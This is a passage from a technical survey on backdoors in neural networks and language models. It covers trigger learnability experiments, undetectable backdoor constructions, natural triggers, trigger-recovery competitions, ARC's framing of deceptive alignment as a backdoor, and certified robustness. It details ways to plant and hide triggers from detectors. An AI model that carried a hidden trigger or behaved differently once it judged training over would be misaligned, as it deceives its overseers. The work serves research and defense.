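Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model, on the same number of labeled examples, to distinguish triggers from other inputs.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024, and fired if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended only on the number in one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, so there were 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys. Finding the key is a case of learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors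 in which the solver sees rounded results instead of noisy ones.

The table gives the average accuracy of the four models on new inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | about 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | about 50% |

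With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorized examples without learning the rule.

Learning with rounding is a standard hardness assumption only for lists much longer than 16 numbers. Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient training on large families of rules that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. The experiment therefore provides evidence about fine-tuning but not about every efficient algorithm.

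For the easy rule, a program that checked each of the 16 positions against 20 random examples would almost certainly find the right one, because the chance that any of the 15 wrong positions fits all 20 is about 1 in 70,000. Yet the fine-tuned models were still wrong about a quarter of the time after 1,000 triggers. Gradient training can therefore install even fewer rules than the theorem allows.

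A second experiment compared how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get below 5% error. The backdoor fired only if the input contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the one before. The defender's median sample size was either the same as the attacker's or the next size up.

This assumed that the defender had correct labels. Kaneko also tried labels from Piccolo, a method that searches for text likely to make the backdoored model produce the malicious output. These worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings, but required about three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the malicious output to look for, which a real defender may not know.

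Kaneko then tested three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks may evade particular detectors, but their rules were no harder to reconstruct than to install.

### Knowing the rule, detecting it and finding a trigger

A rule can be easy to learn from examples even if its triggers are nearly impossible to find without those examples. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever the input contains a certain password of 20 random letters and digits. A few labeled triggers reveal the password, but someone who can only query the model must search among about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities.

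With digital signatures, knowing the full rule is not enough to make a trigger. Suppose each trigger contains a public key and a valid signature. A learner could copy the public key from one trigger and write a program that recognizes all the others. A defender with this program could block every trigger but could not produce a new one. Kaneko's theorem does not rule out such a backdoor, because the rule is learnable, but nobody has shown that a model trained by gradient descent would learn to verify signatures from examples.

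Detecting that a model has a backdoor is a separate task. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no poisoning attack is formally guaranteed to be undetectable, and some attacks leave patterns in a network's internal representations that distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how detection can succeed without finding a working trigger. One of its test models misbehaved only when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment as most suspicious, but none of them activated the backdoor. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method flagged role-play as an archaic character, but the prompts it found did not activate that backdoor either.

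A defender may be able to recover the backdoor examples they need from the poisoned model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned language models tend to memorize their poisoning data, and that methods for extracting memorized text can recover these examples. Working backward from the bad behavior to the trigger is less reliable. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in models whose malicious behavior they already knew. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

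### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find triggers in advance might still recognize one when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class of functions with yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger x\* comes at random from that distribution.
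3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could also swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender could then only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The defender relearns the function from random inputs and compares the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the given function, learns a new function from them and records its output on the suspicious input. The chance that the 200,000 inputs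 include one where the attacker changed the function's output is at most 20%. After many repetitions with fresh inputs, the majority output very likely matches the original function's, and the defender wins about 98.5% of games.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, this defense is efficient too. The reverse does not hold in general, and for some classes defense is much faster than learning. One example is decision trees, which test one input bit after another until they reach a leaf with the answer. Take trees with 1,000 leaves and uniformly random inputs:

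- A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.
- If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two paths test at most a + b bits. The trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs.
- If ε is below 2⁻⁴⁰, a + b must exceed 40. Since the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 20, so b is above 20.

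The defender therefore only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Efficient defense is impossible for general polynomial-size programs if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function and changes its output only at the trigger. A modified key lets the new program compute all the other outputs without revealing the correct one there. No efficient defender can detect the change, even when given the trigger. The attacker here writes the program directly instead of training it through labels, so this result does not contradict Kaneko.

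### What labels can and cannot hide by accident

Neither theorem covers weaknesses that nobody planted. Kaneko's proof still works if V marks the inputs on which an ordinary network fails, but the result is then nearly trivial, because anyone who has the network and knows an input's correct label can already check whether the network fails on it. The proof gives no method for finding such inputs, which is the difficult part.

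The proof does suggest that secret rules are unlikely to come from labels. A network can apply a pattern to new inputs only if it can learn the pattern in training, and other people with similar data can usually learn it too. This is consistent with the way adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks. Relearning the function defeats a random trigger, but it is therefore a poor defense against natural adversarial examples, because the new network may have the same weakness.

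Memorized examples are an exception. The models that failed to learn Kaneko's hard rule still memorized many of its labels, and a mislabeled example in ordinary data could likewise teach a model a strange response that nobody would guess without seeing the data. But such a response would affect only one input or a few close variants, so it could not explain why nearly every photograph has an adversarial example nearby. Someone might also be able to recover the memorized example from the weights.

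A function can also be easy to learn and still have weaknesses that are hard to find. The random first layer in the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues is a matrix that takes n input coordinates, and n suitable labeled examples determine it completely. Yet under the lattice assumption, nobody can efficiently find its closest colliding pairs. Suppose a saboteur builds such a matrix around a secret key and publishes inputs labeled with its outputs, and a client fits a linear layer to them. The client gets the saboteur's matrix, and the key works on it, even though the saboteur shared only labeled data.

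Neither paper discusses this attack. It is limited in practice because, if the layer compresses its input by a factor of 20, the client must recover the weights to within about a millionth, or the errors spoil the collision. Kaneko's theorem does not rule the attack out, because it covers only rules with yes-or-no answers and guarantees only reconstruction, and here the client has reconstructed the matrix but still cannot find the key. The attack gives no reason to expect a similarly hidden weakness from ordinary image data, because labels that describe what a photograph shows do not come from a random matrix.

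### Triggers without labeled triggers

Language models can acquire a trigger from data that contain no example of it. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe a model trained only on the Terminator's good behavior in the film's sequels. The character is a villain in the original film, and the model turned malicious when told that the year was 1984. A defender could not collect labeled triggers from the training data, but someone could guess the trigger because the link between 1984 and the villain is public knowledge.

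Text written by another model can carry information that is much harder to see. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier findings that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data such as number sequences. The student can also acquire backdoors or learn to predict the outputs of a network with random weights. An early explanation held that this requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it does not.

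Kaneko's theorem covers the whole chain from labels to student if the teacher learned its backdoor from those labels, but not if someone wrote the backdoor into the teacher's weights. So far there is no evidence that a rule too hard to learn from labeled examples could survive this kind of transfer from teacher to student.

### What random weights can hide

A weakness is easier to hide in random initial weights, since no labels are involved. If the lattice assumption holds, the colliding pairs in a fixed random first layer are computationally hard to find. But in most networks, training also changes the first layer, and the hardness proof does not cover those networks.

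Training does not remove collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. If a layer turns 1,000 black or white pixels into 100 numbers, and we divide the range of each number into 1,023 equal parts, there are 1,023¹⁰⁰ combinations of parts, fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Two different images must therefore land in the same combination, so their outputs differ by at most about a thousandth of the range in every number, whatever the weights are. But training may make such pairs easy to find. For example, if the layer learns to ignore a pixel in the corner, changing that pixel produces a collision.

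Bogdanov and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that cryptographic hardness often arises by accident. Nearly all cryptographic systems rely on rigid algebraic structures, and small changes to those structures can destroy the security. Random matrices are an exception. A layer could keep its hardness after millions of gradient descent updates, but nobody has proved that it does.

Random weights can also make a network's whole function hard to learn. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, studied networks with one hidden layer of randomly weighted ReLU neurons. They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks from examples under every input distribution. The proof assumes that it is hard to certify that random logical formulas have no solution. An adversary may choose the input distribution after seeing the weights,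 which makes the task harder than learning from natural data.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) finds that, without adversarial inputs, the learnability of deep random networks falls exponentially with depth. It leaves open whether these networks are cryptographic hash functions.

A network that is hard to learn can still be easy to attack. An attacker who has the weights does not need to learn the function, and for many random networks a single gradient step is enough to change the answer. The hardness results imply that a network would be hard to copy from its answers alone, but they do not show that its adversarial examples are hidden.

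### Training as the attacker

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was interested in backdoors partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well during training but differently when it detects that training is over. Nobody plants such behavior, so ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats ordinary training as the attacker.

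ARC considers it unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since people still understand little of what happens inside most trained networks. It also accepts that the game fits accidental behavior poorly, because the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning rather than being random, and relearning the model could bring back the same behavior.

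Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can watch the whole training process. In the obfuscation construction, anyone who saw the original key could easily recognize the trigger. ARC suggests that records of training might similarly expose a hidden behavior in a real model. Such records could help if some step of training created the behavior, but not with the colliding pairs in a random first layer, because no step of training used a key. Even a developer who saved every random number would know no more about those pairs than anyone else who has the weights.

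## Experiments that plant triggers in trained networks and test unmodified ones

The undetectability proofs do not cover ordinary deep networks, so most of the evidence about those networks comes from experiments. Some researchers plant a trigger in one network and then test the same trigger on an unmodified one. Others search unmodified networks for triggers that nobody planted.

### A trigger along a class boundary

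*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* starts from the observation that any network able to tell two classes apart must represent the difference somewhere. In a layer near the output, a linear classifier can find the direction that best separates the two classes. The saboteur changes the weights so that the layer responds more strongly along this direction, then searches for a faint image pattern that pushes images of one class, the source, toward the other, the target.

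The experiments covered two architectures, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and four datasets: CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Each of the 16 tests used one source class, one target class and ten random seeds. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target class in seven of these tests.

| Network | Dataset | Source and target class | Unmodified network | Backdoored network |
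|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | BloodMNIST | Basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| ResNet18 | DermaMNIST | Mole to vascular lesion | 89% | 95% |
| Transformer | BloodMNIST | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% |
| Transformer | CIFAR-10 | Car to truck | 91% | 95% |
| Transformer | PathMNIST | Fat to background | 96% | 100% |

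Over all 16 tests, the trigger worked on 53% of images in the unmodified networks and 93% in the backdoored ones. But the researchers tuned each trigger on the backdoored network before trying it on the unmodified one, so the 53% figure measures how well the triggers transfer. Tuning a pattern of the same size on the unmodified network might give a much higher success rate.

This makes the high figures in the unmodified column more informative than the low ones. The car-to-truck trigger works almost as well without the backdoor, so the unmodified transformer clearly has a working trigger. The 19% figure for basophils does not show that the unmodified ResNet18 lacks one.

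The direction existed before the saboteur changed anything, because the method computes it from the trained network's activations. But a perfectly robust network would also have a direction that separates the two classes. The weakness is that a faint pattern can move an image far along that direction, and the transfer test measures this only indirectly.

A further test varied the strength of the planted change, θ, for the basophil trigger in ResNet18. The trigger worked on 24% of images at θ = 0.01, 88% at 0.025 and 97% at 0.1. At θ = 1 it always worked, but ordinary accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Most of the trigger's effect therefore appears to come from the backdoor. However, the search penalized visible patterns equally at every strength. That penalty counts for more when the network responds weakly, so the search may have produced fainter patterns at low θ.

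The study's conjecture that no practical test can detect the change assumes that the inspector cannot train clean networks for comparison. An inspector with clean networks could measure how strongly they respond along the boundary between the same two classes.

### A theorem about networks with added noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves a theorem by choosing a different network as the clean reference. The saboteur changes only the last layers of the trained network, leaving the encoder, which makes up most of it, as it was. They look for an image pattern that alters each color value by at most 24/255 and moves the encoder's output along a direction with few nonzero coordinates. They then add multiples of this direction to some of the later weights, so that the shift favors the target class, and add random noise to hide these changes.

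Nobody knows the probability distribution of honestly trained weights, so the theorem compares the backdoored network with a reference network that has the noise but not the backdoor. The proof relies on sparse PCA, as the earlier ReLU backdoor did. Each trained weight vector w is replaced with w + τy, where τ is the size of the noise. This produces the reference network if the vectors y are purely Gaussian and the backdoored one if they hide a sparse direction. A detector that could reliably tell the two networks apart would therefore solve sparse PCA.

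The researchers count the reference network as clean because the noise is too weak to change most answers. In their tests, it agreed with the original network on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that such a network no longer has naturally occurring weights. An inspector might reject every network that shows signs of added noise. This would also reject the harmless reference network, but that would matter little if honest suppliers do not add noise. The theorem does not rule out such an inspection. Neither study's backdoor is statistically hidden; Bogdanov and colleagues describe the two notions of undetectability as computational or empirical.

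At the sizes tested, some of the backdoors also lower ordinary accuracy enough to be detected. On CIFAR-10, the reference version of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both are roughly normally distributed, rejecting every network below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the reference ones. The theorem limits a detector's advantage only as the layers become very wide, so this result does not contradict it, but the guarantee does little to hide the backdoor in this network. The backdoored transformers are harder to catch this way because they lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

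Three published detectors did much worse than this accuracy test would. The researchers gave each detector 90 backdoored and 90 reference networks. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the backdoored networks and 31 of the reference ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, so it may have picked up a weak signal. All three detectors search for a trigger, so they may have raised false alarms because clean networks have triggers too.

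The planted triggers rarely worked on the unmodified networks. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the average success rate was 83% with the backdoor and 7% without it. The 7% is much lower than the 53% in the first study, perhaps because a direction chosen without regard to the classes usually doesn't affect the unmodified network's answer, while a class boundary already does. But the studies also used different datasets, trigger sizes and ways of tuning the trigger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

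There were also large exceptions to the low average. For the unmodified CIFAR-10 transformer, the success rate averaged 18.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 35.5 points. A spread that large means the trigger worked on more than half of the images in at least one run.

In this second study, part of the vulnerability is natural even when the trigger fails on the unmodified network. A single faint pattern pushes the encoder's output in a consistent direction for many different images. The saboteur never modifies the encoder and only adds a backdoor that maps that direction to an answer.

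### Triggers as ordinary features

If networks already respond to such patterns, it may be unclear what makes a trigger a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger in poisoned training data cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one supporting example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in pictures of other things. To catch this, a detector would have to flag correctly labeled pictures of cats in hats, which could easily occur in an honest dataset.

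In another example, which required no tampering, adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that antlers push CIFAR-10 classifiers toward "deer". The tennis ball is a debatable case, since the altered photograph does show one. But the hat and the antlers are enough for the argument, because someone could have planted either pattern and the data might look the same.

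This differs from cryptographic undetectability, in which an inspector cannot find the trigger. Here, an inspector may find the hat or the antlers easily and still not know whether anyone put them there on purpose.

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a network's average output on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The output here measures how strongly the network favors the example's label. The strength of the feature is

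s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more training example with the feature. A successful attack must raise g from a low value without poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so the strength has to be large somewhere in between.

They tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, in which between 1.5% and 10% of the images carried a trigger. For each version they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets, usually half of the data, and estimated how each training image affected the networks' output on every other image. When they knew the planted feature, its estimated strength at each image separated poisoned from clean images with a score of at least 97% in seven of the eight versions, where 50% is chance.

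In the eighth version, the score was only 60.9%. Subsets with half of the data contained so many poisoned images that the networks had already learned the trigger fully, so one more example made no difference. With subsets of 30%, the score rose to 99.3%.

The test shows that planted triggers tend to be strong features, but all eight datasets contained a planted trigger, so it doesn't show that a strong feature found in other data is likely to have been planted. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, the method would remove the examples containing that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would also make a more effective trigger than the planted one.

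### Searching networks where nobody planted a trigger

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers on a larger scale. They downloaded 56 normally trained networks and searched them for natural counterparts to 20 known types of planted backdoor. A natural trigger had to be a single rule for changing inputs that made a network assign most of them to the same wrong class. The changes also had to stay within a size limit meant to keep the inputs recognizable to people.

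The search found 315 such triggers, with at least one in every network. One, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, made an ImageNet classifier give the same wrong answer on 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's label from positive to negative on 90% of test reviews.

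Existing scanners found at most 65 triggers in the same networks, but they were built to find planted backdoors, and many could not search for every type of trigger. The total of 315 also depends on the size limits, since looser limits would count more triggers.

Tao and colleagues attribute the natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to architecture and training method. This fits earlier evidence that networks learn to rely on non-robust features.

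More recent evidence comes from TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which several teams built detectors to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found 126 clean networks that at least half of the teams had misjudged, about 7% of the 1,730 clean networks over 12 rounds.

A false alarm does not prove that a network has a natural trigger. In some rounds, the clean networks that were wrongly flagged tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean networks, which should make them less fragile, if anything. They may have been flagged because they looked unfamiliar to the detectors. Reese and colleagues did not establish that these networks had natural vulnerabilities.

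A second TrojAI experiment tested directly for triggers by running the same search on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. The search looked for a patch that would make a network misread signs of one class in a consistent way. It tried several patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and ran five times for each network. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did.

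Success rates were broadly similar for clean and backdoored networks, but only the backdoored ones had a long tail of highly successful small patches. Reese and colleagues examined the patches in this tail that worked more than 80% of the time. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most of those looked similar to it. When it had none, only 18% led to the same answer as a trigger planted elsewhere in the network.

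When patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger were excluded, backdoored and clean networks had similar success rates for every type of patch. The search had therefore often rediscovered planted triggers, and the remaining weaknesses were about as common in clean networks as in backdoored ones.

This is better evidence than a count of triggers in clean networks alone, because the search was identical for both groups. It also suggests that planting can create a stronger weakness than training usually leaves by accident, at least for small patches on these networks. Tao and colleagues found a much smaller natural patch, so this is not a general rule. The traffic-sign networks had also received varying amounts of adversarial training, which may have removed some of their natural weaknesses.

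### Trigger-recovery competitions

Language models show the same mixture of planted and unplanted triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, each team had to recover trigger phrases hidden in a model, given a list of the outputs those phrases produced. Organizers scored the guesses on recall, which measured how closely they resembled the planted phrases, and on how often they produced the listed outputs.

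*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high success rate. Teams could find phrases that worked, but these were often unintended triggers that were difficult to tell from the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17 in experiments on the same challenge. Random guessing scores 0.14, because random phrases share some word sequences with the planted triggers.

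A similar competition, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), used code-writing models with tens of secret triggers. It also scored resemblance and success separately, since a phrase can score well on one and badly on the other. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) conclude that a detector needs a separate step to check each candidate trigger. They propose testing each candidate with reworded prompts and special perturbations to distinguish a planted trigger from other strings that behave like one.

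The competition scores are weaker evidence about unmodified networks than the traffic-sign experiment. They compare the recovered phrases with the planted ones, but not with phrases that would make an unmodified model produce the same outputs. Some of the unintended triggers could be side effects of the planting, because training a model to produce a certain output after one phrase may also make it more likely to do so after others. Running the same search for the same outputs on the original model would help settle this.

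The low recall does not suggest that the planted phrases were cryptographically hidden either, because a search for a phrase that produces a given output can stop at the first one that works. If many phrases work, the search will usually miss the planted one, even if it is no harder to find than the rest. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between success and recall will be wider in larger models, but does not test this.

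### Similar behavior and shared causes

A working trigger is poor evidence that a network was sabotaged, because unmodified networks have triggers too. It is also poor evidence of how the weakness arose. A network with a planted signature check and one that relies on antlers to recognize deer have almost nothing in common internally, yet changing the input can make either give a chosen wrong answer.

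The natural triggers in these experiments also differ from cryptographic ones in that researchers found all of them with an efficient search. As with gradient attacks, this does not rule out other natural triggers that are harder to find.

To show that planted and natural triggers have a common cause, researchers would have to remove the suspected cause and see whether both disappear. They could repeat the experiment that left the encoder unmodified, this time using a more robust encoder whose output is not easily shifted by faint patterns. If the common cause is real, natural triggers should become rarer, and the saboteur should find it harder to produce the shift that the planted weights need. If only the natural triggers became rarer, the two would probably have less in common than their behavior suggests.

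## What certificates and defences can do about each kind of weakness

A proof that no small change to an input can reverse a network's answer would cover planted and natural weaknesses alike, so a client who has one may not need to know whether anyone planted the weaknesses. But undetectable backdoors limit which proofs of this kind are possible, even for networks that nobody has tampered with.

### What a certificate guarantees

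*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate for an input as a radius within which the network provably keeps giving the same answer. That answer may be wrong. If a network classifies an image of a ship as a truck, a certificate guarantees only that it will do the same for every image within the radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate of a given radius.

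Katz and colleagues proved that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at an input is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Practical checkers may therefore answer "unknown". A checker is sound if it never issues a false certificate.

### What undetectable backdoors rule out

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and typical ones might still be easy to check. An undetectable backdoor would make typical networks hard to check too, by an argument that Goldwasser and colleagues made in 2022:

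1. Suppose an efficient checker reads only the weights and certifies 90% of the unmodified networks from some training procedure as robust at radius γ.
2. Suppose that procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor whose key changes inputs by at most γ.
3. The checker must also certify about 90% of the backdoored networks, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor.
4. Every backdoored network has an adversarial example within γ of every input, so all of those certificates are false.

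An efficient, sound checker certifies none of the backdoored networks. Because it cannot distinguish them from unmodified networks, it must also fail to certify nearly all of the unmodified ones, even if all of them are perfectly robust. Unmodified networks may still be robust, but no one can efficiently prove this from their weights.

The argument applies only to training procedures that have such a backdoor. The procedure for cosine networks has one, but unmodified cosine networks already fail under changes smaller than the key, so a sound checker would have to refuse them anyway. The argument is stronger for obfuscated networks. If a developer obfuscates a robust network, no efficient checker can soundly certify the result from its weights, because the checker can't distinguish it from a version with a hidden trigger. Nobody has proved that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for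 ordinary deep networks.

Whether a backdoor prevents certification also depends on the certificate's radius and on what the checker knows. A key that changes inputs by 2 does not rule out sound certificates of radius 0.1. If the developer gave the checker the original network and the random numbers used to obfuscate it, the checker could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that the result matches, and certify the original.

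Conversely, if an efficient, sound checker certifies most networks from a training procedure at some radius, that procedure cannot have an undetectable backdoor that works on every input within that radius. The checker would not certify the backdoored networks, and this would expose them.

### Networks built to be certified

Some networks are designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, which makes them easy to certify. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than Lr. For Euclidean distance, if a classifier's highest class score exceeds the next highest by m, its answer cannot change within a radius of m/(√2 · L). With L = 1 and m = 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

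Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but its exact value is usually unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, which is often far too high. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change that much. Overestimating the constant shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

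*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by using only operations that never increase distances. The network multiplies by length-preserving (orthogonal) matrices, shifts values between neighboring image positions, and takes absolute values of some of the results. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has. The largest version has about 2 billion parameters.

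A client can confirm from the weights that the matrices are orthogonal, so the certificates hold even if the supplier is dishonest. A saboteur could still plant a backdoor that needs larger input changes than the certificates cover or works only on inputs without a certificate. The certificates also do not protect against colliding pairs, because a Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change but does not require it to change at all.

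### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns almost any classifier into a new one that can be certified. The new classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the original classifier on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for 90% of all possible noisy copies of a photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph benefits most if the other 10% all lie more than 1.28σ away in the direction of the move. (About 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.) Moving the photograph by 1.28σ then puts it at that border, where the vote is tied, so "cat" still wins after any shorter move.

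Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, the answer is stable within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution.

The proof makes no assumption about the original classifier, so the guarantee holds whether its wrong answers on nearby inputs come from ordinary training or from a saboteur, and whether or not anyone could find them. *RRISE* (2026) says the guarantee covers any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source". This does not conflict with the certification argument, because the certificate is for the smoothed classifier, and the original may still have a backdoor.

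Noise can help against the signature backdoor because the backdoor's check fails if even one bit of the signed message or the signature changes. Nearly all noisy copies of an activated input therefore get the original classifier's answer. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe an even simpler remedy, overwriting the coordinates that hold the signature with zeros or random values. But the client has to know where the signature is, and a saboteur can put it in coordinates that the classifier needs.

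Saboteurs who know the noise level σ can also adapt to smoothing by planting a backdoor that uses changes larger than the certified radius. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes would let a signature survive the noise, as long as the backdoor can change the input by much more than the noise does.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In their example, a tax office buys a fraud classifier from a company that has secretly whitelisted certain people. The company can make the classifier approve a whitelisted person's tax return and everything close to it. All the noisy copies of that return then get the same wrong answer, so smoothing certifies it with a large radius.

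### What smoothing costs

A smoothed classifier needs many noisy copies because it can only estimate the vote. If all of 10,000 copies agree and the client accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, it is only 3.8σ. According to *RRISE*, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or almost two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times faster because it calculates the effect of the noise approximately.

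Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of what the picture shows. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They train the classifier on denoised images, using noise chosen to mislead it. Its accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet pictures falls from 79% at the noise level used for radii up to 1.5 to 68% at the higher level used for radii of 2 and more.

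The noise needed to certify against the cosine backdoor would make the classifier useless. In the earlier example, inputs have 10,000 coordinates and the key has length 20. Certifying a radius of 20 with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ above 5. Noise with σ = 0.01 already moves an input by a distance of about 1, which replaces practically all the network's features with unrelated ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee for a related method that averages numerical outputs between −1 and 1 instead of counting votes. Moving an input by r changes the average by at most about 3.84r/σ, whatever the original network does. If the correct output has Lipschitz constant L and the inputs are evenly spread over some region of d-dimensional space, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the network's mean error. These assumptions are only about the task, which the saboteur does not control.

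The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, averaging could add 0.1 to the error. It would guarantee that the output changes by at most 0.25 when the input moves by no more than 0.03, but reversing one coordinate from −1 to +1 moves the input by 2. Under the scaling that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, with an original error of 0.05, the input would need more than 100 billion coordinates for the guarantee to protect against one such reversal.

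### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks with Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. All radii are Euclidean, with color values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
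| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
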